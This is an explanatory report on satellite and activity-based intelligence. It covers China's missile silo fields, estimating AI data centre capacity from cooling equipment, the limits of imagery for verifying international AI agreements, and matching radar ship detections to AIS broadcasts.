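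Researchers are trying to build software that can describe what it finds. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned SMART's labels into questions that a language model can learn to answer from satellite images. They cut out 21,837 Sentinel-2 pictures of construction sites and attached questions about each site's type, phase and location. They also paired images of the same site from different dates to produce about 2.3 million questions about change. They want a model to be able to identify a finished building as probably a data centre, which would reduce the time needed to judge what a site is as well as the time needed to notice it.

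The paper describes the data and the training method but does not yet report how well a model answers. The data also limits what a model could learn, because most of the pictures are only about 50 pixels wide, many sites have just one or a few usable images, and the labels distinguish only broad types such as "industrial" and "commercial". A model trained on this data might learn to recognise a factory without learning what the factory makes.

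Repeated radar images are already used to monitor known sites. After international monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme under the 2015 agreement ended, ICEYE's satellites took daily images, at the same hour and from the same angle, of nine sites that US and Israeli strikes had damaged in 2025, according to isstracker.pl's *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view*. A constant angle makes shadows and leaning walls look the same in each image, so any difference is more likely to be a real change on the ground. The images showed extensive damage and little sign of rebuilding. Robert Cardillo, a former director of NGA, added the qualification "at least not where anyone could see them".

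Worldwide search remains further off. NGA's July 2026 request for global change detection was mainly about updating maps. Software for that purpose can wait for several images to confirm a new road before reporting it. To give warning, it would have to report sooner, which would leave analysts with more false alarms to check.

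## China's missile silo fields and the question of purpose

In the summer of 2021, American researchers announced that China was building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. They had found the fields by eye in satellite images. The first had been visible for more than a year before they found it, but they found the other two within six weeks because they then knew what to look for. Ruling out an innocent explanation took months more, and it is still uncertain how many of the silos hold missiles.

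### From a training area to three silo fields

The first clue was a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, came across it and worked out where the exercise took place. His colleague Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that this led him to an unidentified missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where China was building new types of silo. Kristensen described the area, near the city of Jilantai, in September 2019. By early 2021, builders there were covering silo sites with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter.

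In April 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, warned Congress about the growth of China's arsenal. The warning prompted Kristensen and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies to start separate searches for new silos. Lewis and a colleague, Decker Eveleth, spent weeks studying commercial satellite images, according to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). Eveleth then found a silo field near Yumen, in Gansu province.

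In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 silos under construction across about 1,800 square kilometres, each roughly 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. They recognised the domes because they had seen similar ones at Jilantai. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, connected each possible launch control centre to ten silos.

Korda searched outwards from Yumen and found the same grid near Hami, 380 kilometres to the north-west. Only 14 sites had domes at that point, according to Yeni Safak's *US scientists claim China building 2nd missile silo field*, but he predicted about 110 silos from the layout. Rod Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found a third field near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, he matched its spacing, excavation and domes to those of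 the known sites.

The publication dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. The start dates come from the researchers themselves, who differ slightly on Hami and Ordos. Kristensen and Korda (2021) give the earlier date for each.

| Field | First visible work | Publicly identified | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 30 June 2021 | 15 to 16 months |
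| Hami | February or March 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 5 to 6 months |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | 12 August 2021 | 3 to 4½ months |

The falling lags between the start of construction and detection overstate how much the searchers improved. Work at Hami and Ordos began in 2021, so any search that found them that summer would have produced a short lag. The intervals between announcements are better evidence of learning. Hami was announced 26 days after Yumen, and Ordos 17 days after Hami.

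### Where the time went at Yumen

Waiting for images accounts for very little of the delay. Planet's satellites were photographing the area almost daily, and a standard dome covers 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels in their images. Lewis and Eveleth at first thought construction had begun after February 2021, but when they went back through older images, they found earlier work they had overlooked.

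Most of the delay therefore came before the search began. About 13 months passed before Richard's warning prompted the search, which then took ten weeks at most. There was also less to see for most of that time, because the bulk of the construction came after February 2021. The first 11 shelters at Yumen, built between March and October 2020, were solid sheds similar to some that had covered silos at Jilantai, but a non-specialist could easily have mistaken them for warehouses.

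High-resolution images were impractical for searching all of China. Lewis and Eveleth note that a typical one covers about 78 square kilometres, so covering the Yumen field would take 24 images and covering the whole country roughly 124,000. They used Planet's coarser images to find the domes, then asked the company for frequent close-ups.

Once analysts knew what the domes and grid looked like, they could recognise them in coarser images. Lee worked from free Sentinel-2 images, in which a dome at Ordos fills fewer than 50 pixels. His last image dates from 9 August, and he published three days later. The automated search for missile sites in south-east China suggests that a program could have learned the same pattern. Before 2021, however, it would have had only a few examples to learn from, all at Jilantai.

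Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, tried to narrow the search for new silo fields using the terrain of the three known ones. He looked for bare or scrubby land with a slope under 2 degrees, at least 25 metres of soil above the bedrock, and a railway within 81 kilometres. This produced eight candidate areas. The method assumes that China will choose similar ground again, and Faust acknowledges that the railway rule excluded a large part of the south-west that otherwise looked suitable.

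The lags in the table measure how long public detection took. US agencies probably identified Yumen earlier, but their public statements do not reveal when. In its annual reports on China for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the Pentagon said that China appeared to be considering silos for a new missile, the DF-41. Kristensen and other analysts concluded that Richard already knew of the fields when he addressed Congress in April 2021. If so, the government took less than 14 months to detect Yumen, and may have taken much less.

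After the Hami announcement, Strategic Command tweeted that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to Republic World's *China building second nuclear missile base, say experts citing satellite imagery* (2021). In August, Richard encouraged amateurs to "keep looking". The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* described this as a strong hint that more silos remained to be found. The Pentagon did not publish the locations and layout of the three fields until December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

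### Silos or wind turbines

ABC 17 News reported that some Chinese media outlets had suggested the Yumen site was a wind farm, although Beijing did not confirm this. Chinese military observers quoted by Liu and Huang rejected the silo reports, arguing that silos would be too vulnerable to attack and relied on obsolete technology. *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy*, published in Pearls and Irritations, later revived the wind-farm explanation, arguing that silos need to be about 10 kilometres apart and that the domes could just as easily cover turbine foundations.

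The domes alone could not show what the sites were for, because anyone pouring large foundations around Jilantai might want a heated shelter. Winter temperatures there fall below −25°C, which can freeze and crack fresh concrete, and sandstorms are common. Some Chinese wind farms also form regular patterns in low-resolution images, though their turbines stand much closer together than the silos.

Stronger evidence came once builders began removing the shelters. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, written in autumn 2021, draws on hundreds of images. By then, the shelters were gone from more than 40 suspected silos, 29 of them at Yumen. The images showed what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound, with small buildings beside it and an access road with wide turns that would suit long vehicles. Images of some sites taken before the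 shelters went up showed circular pits and curved sections that could form a silo's walls. The same features appeared at Jilantai, where a satellite had also photographed what seemed to be a missile being loaded. In sharp images, the structures at a wind farm were much smaller than those at the suspected silos and looked different.

This evidence was far more decisive than the domes, because a turbine foundation doesn't need a hatch. It came about four months after the Yumen announcement, because analysts had to wait for the builders to uncover their work. Radar gave them only a limited view before then. In July 2021, Capella Space imaged a dome at Yumen and detected the outlines of structures through the fabric, with signs of activity at the centre, but analysts could make out little else.

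Even then, the federation kept using the words "suspected" and "apparent" and warned readers about confirmation bias. It also saw some evidence that turbines might stand between the silos at Yumen, so a photograph of a turbine there would not have ruled out silos.

### How many silos hold missiles

China had reasons to leave many of the silos empty. Lewis suspected a "shell game", in which a few missiles move among many silos so that an attacker who can't tell which ones are loaded has to target them all. Eveleth was neutral on this. In the late 1970s the United States planned something similar, with 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters. China studied the idea in the 1980s but dug shallow holes disguised as silos instead.

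In *A Second Silo Field* (2021), an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast, Lewis estimated how many of China's roughly 226 silos, the total then known or expected, would survive an American attack. He assumed that one American warhead has a 66% chance of destroying a silo and that the United States fires two at each. The chance that a silo survives both is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%, so about 26 silos would survive. If only 22 held missiles, two or three missiles would survive on average, and with three warheads each they could still deliver about eight warheads. The United States would have used 452 warheads, and a silo costs far less than a missile.

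Analysts disagreed about what the discovery of further fields implied. Kristensen and Korda asked why China would build more than one field if it only wanted a shell game, while Lewis thought that extra silos made the strategy more attractive. The satellite images were consistent with both positions.

Later assessments point to a larger force than Lewis expected. In its 2024 report on China, the Pentagon assessed that "at least some" of the silos held missiles, and in the 2025 edition it put the number at more than 100, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. That is about a third of the total, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026). The other 200 or so may be empty. The missiles are DF-31-class, whereas Lewis and Eveleth had thought the silos were probably for the DF-41.

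The early count for Ordos was also low. Lee identified 29 sites in August 2021 and predicted at least 30 to 36 silos. The three fields now have room for 320 silos, which implies about 90 at Ordos if the estimates for the other two fields were right.

A loaded silo may still lack a nuclear warhead. Kristensen (2026) estimates that China keeps most of its warheads in storage and that only about 34 might have been on missiles in January 2026, though with considerable uncertainty. Dozens more warheads, some of them for the new silos, were probably finished or in production. Satellite images can't show what is under a closed silo hatch, so analysts also use other evidence for such estimates.

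These delays still left some warning time. Public detection took 15 to 16 months, but builders at Yumen had months of surface work left in autumn 2021, at least 18 months after they started. The first loaded missiles probably came years later.

### Why seeing a facility does not establish its purpose

The silos were comparatively easy to interpret because a silo has few other uses. Many industrial and military facilities are harder to interpret because they share a basic design with something harmless. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that satellites had photographed two new octagonal installations near the Hami field, and that their purpose was still unclear.

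*Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes a large circular excavation near Shiraz, in south-west Iran, for a 30-storey cylindrical hotel beside a shopping mall. An analyst with only the satellite images could reasonably have argued that it was a nuclear reactor, because the concrete foundation resembled the early stages of Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak and Iran had told the IAEA that it planned a research reactor at Shiraz. The hotel was easy to identify from construction websites and photographs that local people had posted online. Pabian presents this as a possible mistake and does not report that anyone made it.

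Ordinary buildings have also come under suspicion in real cases. A plant in north-east Syria was alleged to be enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. Researchers studied photographs and built a three-dimensional model of the plant, and a German journalist interviewed the engineer who had built it. They concluded that it was a cotton-spinning mill. In 2013 a self-described former CIA analyst drew attention to a "mystery complex" in western China. A blogger who knew the area recognised it as an industrial park.

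Analysts may also know a site's purpose but not how quickly work there is progressing. AI has helped with this at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation tracked construction of a centrifuge assembly hall inside a mountain, where satellites could not photograph it. They used Orbital Insight software to count vehicles in 84 images taken between May 2018 and May 2021.

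The researchers used this and other evidence to date the start of work to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. The number of vehicles then rose ninefold in three months and fell the following spring. By then workers had hardened the roads and built a new car park, so the researchers judged that most of the construction was over and that fitting out the hall would take another 18 to 24 months. The 15-day window for the start date is close to the 13-day average gap between their images, so more frequent images might have narrowed it.

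The researchers first described the new facility publicly in December 2020, about three months after work began. Yumen took five times as long to be described publicly, although it was far larger and lay in the open. This compares only two sites, but it fits the expectation that analysts notice changes sooner at sites they already watch.

Analysts can use vehicle counts to date construction work and measure its pace, but the counts would look much the same if the site were a hotel. The conclusion that Iran was building a centrifuge hall therefore has to rest on other information, such as the tunnels' position beside an existing enrichment plant. Data centres present the same problem, because their exteriors reveal little about what their owners use the computers for.

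### From a suspicious feature to a judgement

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears at weapons sites as at other sites. Suppose software finds new construction across a large region, and experience suggests one weapons site for every 1,000 ordinary ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. One of the new sites has a double fence with guard towers, which in this invented example appears at half of weapons sites and 1% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the odds become 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20. The probability that this is a weapons site is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

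Counting sites gives the same answer. Among 20 weapons sites and 20,000 ordinary ones, 10 weapons sites and 200 ordinary sites would have the fence. An analyst who reported every fenced site as a weapons site would be wrong 20 times for each time they were right, but looking only at fenced sites would still cut the list from 20,020 to 210.

The table continues the example for a suspected silo. The ratios are illustrative, and the times come from the Chinese fields and from the satellite constellations discussed earlier.

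| Further evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close-up shows a deep circular pit | 4 | 1 to 5 | Hours to days, if builders have not covered it |
| Trenches connect ten such sites to one bunker | 10 | 2 to 1 | Months, until builders dig them |
| The shelter comes off and reveals a hatch | 20 | 40 to 1 | Several more months |
| A crane lowers a missile into the hole | 100 | 4,000 to 1 | About two years at Jilantai |

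In this example, the evidence that arrives first is the weakest. More satellites would provide the first close-up sooner, but analysts would still have to wait for the builders to dig trenches or remove a shelter. At Jilantai, workers began preparing one silo site in July 2019, and a satellite photographed the apparent loading operation there in summer 2021. By the time such evidence appears, the weapon may be nearly ready to use.

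Evidence from the ground can be faster to get and more conclusive. The photographs from Shiraz would have settled the question of the hotel as soon as someone looked for them. Tourists rarely post pictures of remote military sites, so analysts may need intercepted messages or a human source. An agency may already have these, or may need years to obtain them.

Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds independent information. An airlock on a dome adds almost none, because inflatable domes need airlocks whatever is underneath. Treating the dome and the airlock as separate clues would therefore overstate the odds, as would counting ten reports based on the same satellite image separately.

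Experience also changes both the prior and the likelihood ratios. Before 2019, few analysts could have estimated how much more likely a shelter of this kind was to appear at a silo than at another construction site. After Yumen, Korda had good reason to think that more fields might exist and that a 3-kilometre grid of domes was strong evidence of silos. Analysts have no such experience with a kind of facility nobody has built before.

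A builder who understands the signature can manipulate it. Syria built its reactor at Al Kibar mostly below ground, gave it a false exterior that resembled the old Byzantine forts nearby, buried its utilities and kept visible security to a minimum. In the worked example, the absence of a guarded fence would roughly halve the odds of a weapons site, from 1-to-1,000 to about 1-to-2,000. If the builder is known to leave out fences on purpose, their absence should not lower the odds at all.

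## AI data centres seen from orbit

AI data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, offer a present-day test of how well outsiders can follow fast industrial growth. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in one public database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. These sites are much easier to follow than a secret project would be, because most owners announce their projects and apply for permits, so researchers can check what they infer from images against published facts.

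Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released its database in November 2025. Krawec, an imagery analyst who had contributed to it, then assessed the method in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Finding and recognising a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually learn a data centre's town or county from a company announcement, news story or social media post, then search Google Earth and free Sentinel-2 images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified a similar Amazon site in Indiana.

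Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse may be just as large, but it has loading bays along its edges. Substations in the United States usually stand in the open, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors. Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and a roof was finished, but counting fans requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

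Permits fill some of the gaps. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, which gives their number and capacity. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

### From cooling fans to chips

The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. It then calculates:

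IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

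One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), and a permit lists a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each completed building there at only 79 MW. The match with the permit therefore supports the estimate of cooling capacity, but not an estimate of the chips' power use.

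Epoch could compare its model with a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was close in both. In cases with other reference values, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values, though Epoch had used the reference data to tune the model. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (GW) because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

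The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment. Epoch then expresses the total as H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance.

Images do not show which chips are inside, so Epoch usually infers the model from the owner and the opening date. A wrong guess could cause a larger error than any mistake in counting fans. At Omaha, the first 79 MW building opened in April 2024 with an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third added 111,000 when it opened around the end of June 2026. Epoch expects a fifth building to add 401,000 in July 2028, ten times as many as the first, with the same amount of power.

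### Colossus and its gas turbines

Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with a stated capacity of 200,000 AI chips. Satellite images show cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Krawec reports that Epoch used this cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

The substations gave a narrower estimate. The local utility had published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. Later images showed a third, about the same size as the second, which suggested another 150 MW and a total of 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that the first two were together supplying 150 MW and that it expected to provide another 150 MW that autumn. The estimate was within 3% of the announced total, but it depended on the utility's labels.

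The power range leaves the number of chips uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Adding Epoch's 14% for IT overhead brings that to about 1.5 kW. If every chip at Colossus were an H100 and the peak PUE were 1.4, a site using 200 to 500 MW would have between 96,000 and 241,000 chips. That range includes both the company's figure and a figure half as large.

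The images were more useful for checking the site's gas turbines. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025 a chartered aircraft photographed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12. Krawec thinks a satellite image could also have revealed the original violation.

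This check was easy because the limit applied to turbines, which were visible at a known address, so nobody had to estimate how many chips they powered. But counting the turbines at a data centre does not always reveal its full power supply. For a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

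### What the images showed at Ajman

The developer Khazna is building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. Krawec compared satellite images of the site with the company's announcements.

| Date | Satellite images | Khazna's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Two cleared, fenced construction yards and some storage units | None yet |
| 14–15 October 2024 | The site's outline and disturbed ground | Construction has begun and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 |
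| 3 April 2025 | Foundations still incomplete | |
| 21 April 2025 | | The "steel structures" are complete and the first phase is due in December 2026 |
| 22 August 2025 | Steel framework nearing completion | |
| 13 November 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

The builders could not have finished the steelwork in the 18 days between the April image and the press release, because images from 28 May and 10 June show them still working on the foundations. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The original opening date was also ambitious, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

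Satellite images showed clearing more than five months before Khazna named the project, but the yards could have been for almost anything, including an extension of the housing development next door. As with the Chinese silos, the best evidence of purpose appears late in construction. Cooling equipment, the most distinctive feature, usually arrives after the roof and outer walls, and builders were still working on the roof in November 2025. An observer who had never read the announcement would therefore have waited at least 18 months from the first image to see this equipment. If the first phase opens in December 2026, that leaves at most 13 months of warning.

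### How much of the world's computing is covered

Epoch AI tracks 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. It estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its coverage was about 15% in November 2025.

The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises the largest. But sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power, and some occupy commercial or industrial buildings that look ordinary from outside. Even some large buildings lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch expects this to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

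Coverage is also weaker outside the United States, where permits may not be available online. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Some of the chips in China left no ordinary sales record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

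### Searching for an unknown data centre

Krawec concludes that optical imagery works well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding data centres from scratch. The buildings can be too generic to recognise, and recent sharp images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. Once a site is finished, little changes on the outside. At Omaha, Epoch dated the opening of the second building to November 2024 but was not confident until April 2025 that the building was operating.

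Images taken during construction can also show things that the finished building hides. Foundations, for instance, may show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of computer racks, but only until the roof goes on. Someone who discovers the site later would need archived images from before then.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that a classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. A 10 MW facility, enough for about 10,000 H100s, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. The cooling units of a 1 MW facility look like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 0.1 MW facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping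 container.

The result comes from a single analysis and measures recall, not precision, so false alarms could still overwhelm a nationwide search. Krawec says automated detection of data centres is still mainly conceptual, partly because they are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

A size limit measured in megawatts also becomes less useful as chips improve. By Epoch's figures for Omaha, 10 MW of IT power supported about 5,000 H100-equivalents in the first building and would support about 51,000 in the fifth. A site too small for the classifier could therefore hold ten times as much computing capacity in 2028 as in 2024.

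### Whether imagery could verify an AI agreement

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit the most powerful AI systems by monitoring the chips needed to train them. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine from them the number, type or power consumption of the chips. Krawec accepts that roofs hide the chips, but values images as an independent check on construction and a basis for rough estimates of capacity.

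Epoch's results since then partly address the objection about power, but not the one about chips. Epoch often cannot tell which company is using a data centre, let alone whether the company is training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement that restricted what companies do with their chips would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building. Images would be more useful for checking that a declared site had not gained another hall or more cooling units.

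*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes looking for undeclared data centres by combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspicious places. It warns that data centres that were underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find this way. Scher and Thiergart also suggest using whistleblowers, spies and analysis of the power grid, but a site that generated its own electricity would not show up in grid records. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to power 100,000 H100s covertly with similar reactors.

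*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines sites of that size on the seabed. It finds that a working site could stay completely hidden. Governments would have a much better chance of detecting it during construction or maintenance if they used radar and optical satellites to watch cable-laying ships and fabrication yards. The builder's main obstacle is that large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its owner could disguise the excavation as mining.

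### How large a concealed project could be

Chip sales records give a rough upper limit on hidden computing power. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

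The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that under an agreement between the United States and China, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises these estimates.

That decade is an estimate of how long the project would take to become dangerous, not how long it would stay hidden. If the estimate is right, detection could take several years and still leave some warning. But the estimate assumes that both governments already track new chips and restrict AI research. Better algorithms would shorten the time, because a covert project could do more with the same chips.

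According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for the chance of detection. The group behind the estimate acknowledges substantial uncertainty, and its members had different intuitions.

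The median is larger than any data centre Epoch now tracks. Colossus 2, the largest by computing capacity, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power. With the same mix of chips, the hidden project would need about 1.3 GW, which its owner could divide among roughly 130 sites of 10 MW each. Each site would then be harder to recognise from orbit, but the project would need more builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

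## Activity-based intelligence and the mapping of untracked ships

A secret project divided among many ordinary-looking buildings might leave little for a camera to find, but its deliveries, workers and radio traffic could appear in other records. Analysts who use activity-based intelligence (ABI) look for such traces by matching records from many sources by place and time. US analysts developed the method to find insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its supporters think it can reveal activity that nobody was looking for. Little of that work is public. The most detailed published example is a civilian study that compared radar images of the sea with the positions ships broadcast.

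### From roadside bombs to NGA

In Iraq, the US Army used an airborne camera system called Constant Hawk to photograph wide areas repeatedly. Defense Industry Daily's *Walking Back the Cat* describes how analysts could compare pictures of the same place to find disturbed earth, which might mean a buried bomb. After an explosion, they could search the archive to see when the site had changed, which helped catch the people who planted the bombs.

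Dave Gauthier, who led NGA's work on ABI, dates the wider method to 2004–2006. In Trajectory's *A Better Toolbox* (2012), he said that imagery analysts posted to Iraq and Afghanistan began putting data from several branches of intelligence into one large database. Location was the only thing all the records had in common. When new information came in about an address, analysts could look up everything else recorded there, follow a link to another address, and so work through a terrorist network.

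The name "activity-based intelligence" (ABI) came later, and Biltgen and Ryan's textbook on the method, excerpted in *Lecture on The Challenge of Counterintelligence Cultures* (2020), traces it to a Pentagon project that began in 2008 as a pamphlet on persistent surveillance. NGA's director, Letitia Long, promoted ABI at an industry conference in 2012, and that December the agency gave BAE Systems a $60 million contract for ABI tools and support. NGA asked companies for more ABI work in February 2017, according to Intelligence Community News. Maven Smart System, which puts 179 sources on one map, now applies much the same idea on a far larger scale.

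### How the method works

Suppose there are four records about a remote valley. A satellite image shows a new road, a customs form lists a large electrical transformer, a receiver has picked up an unfamiliar radio signal, and a local newspaper reports complaints about lorries at night. None of these would justify a warning on its own.

ABI analysts first tie every record to a place and a time. An image or a signal already has coordinates, a form may have a delivery address, and a newspaper may name a village. The textbook's response to critics who object that much information has no location is that analysts can often work one out from context. For example, a poem about a summer's day may not describe a particular place, but analysts who know the date and the poet's home can infer where the poet probably wrote it.

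Analysts then join the records before interpreting them. Traditionally, specialists in each kind of source decide what is worth reporting, and only their finished reports reach someone who can combine them. An imagery specialist might see no reason to report one road, so nobody would connect it with the transformer.

The method also treats all sources alike at the start, so analysts do not set the newspaper aside because the radio intercept is secret. It also lets analysts use old records that become relevant later, since the road may have appeared two years before the customs form. Gauthier compares the archive to a police fingerprint database and gives the example of storing the licence plate of every vehicle in Baghdad, although most would never matter.

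### Watching a list of targets

Film was scarce, so CORONA's planners ranked the places they most wanted to photograph. This was reasonable because Soviet forces were large and slow enough for occasional pictures to capture most of what they did. But the approach depends on already knowing where to look. The textbook divides analysts' work into four tasks according to what they know at the start. The examples in the table come from cases discussed earlier.

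| | Known place | Unknown place |
|---|---|---|
| Known kind of activity | *Monitoring*: counting aircraft at an airfield | *Search*: looking for missile sites in south-east China |
| Unknown kind of activity | *Research*: working out what a new building at a watched base is for | *Discovery*: finding a kind of factory nobody has built before |

ABI is mainly for discovery, the hardest of the four. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, Lopez cites Susan Kalweit, NGA's director of analysis, as saying that the agency's analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in familiar places.

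Joining data first could also reduce how much analysts have to read. *Activity Based Intelligence Revolutionizing Military Intelligence Analysis*, an article in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, suggests that analysts could examine the relevant 20% of collected data in detail instead of about 80%. But they would choose that 20% largely by looking for records that coincide, so they could miss a quiet building site that appears in only one source.

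### Matching ships to their signals

Many large ships carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position. Some vessels have no transponder, and some crews switch theirs off. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, Nature, 2024) combined 2 petabytes of satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS messages to measure how much activity AIS misses. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

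They started with 753,030 radar images from ESA's Sentinel-1 satellites, which have a resolution of about 20 metres. Ships reflect radar more strongly than open water, so a program compared each pixel with the sea around it and marked it as a possible ship if

brightness > mean + *n* × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation describe the surrounding water. The researchers set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, to keep the detection rate for small vessels steady. A neural network then rejected false detections and estimated each vessel's length.

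The harder step was deciding which detections were ships that had broadcast their positions. A ship's messages seldom coincide with the moment of the image. Using a method that Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, had developed for fishing boats in the open ocean, the researchers drew on about 10 billion past positions to build 1,296 probability maps. Each map shows where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be a given number of minutes before or after a message. They scored every possible pairing of a ship and a detection:

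score = *p* × *L*(detect) × *L*(match)

Here *p* comes from the probability maps and measures how likely the ship was to be at that spot. *L*(detect) is the chance that the radar would have detected the ship, and *L*(match) reflects how well the ship's recorded length agrees with its length in the image. The program accepted the best pairing, removed both members from the list and repeated the process.

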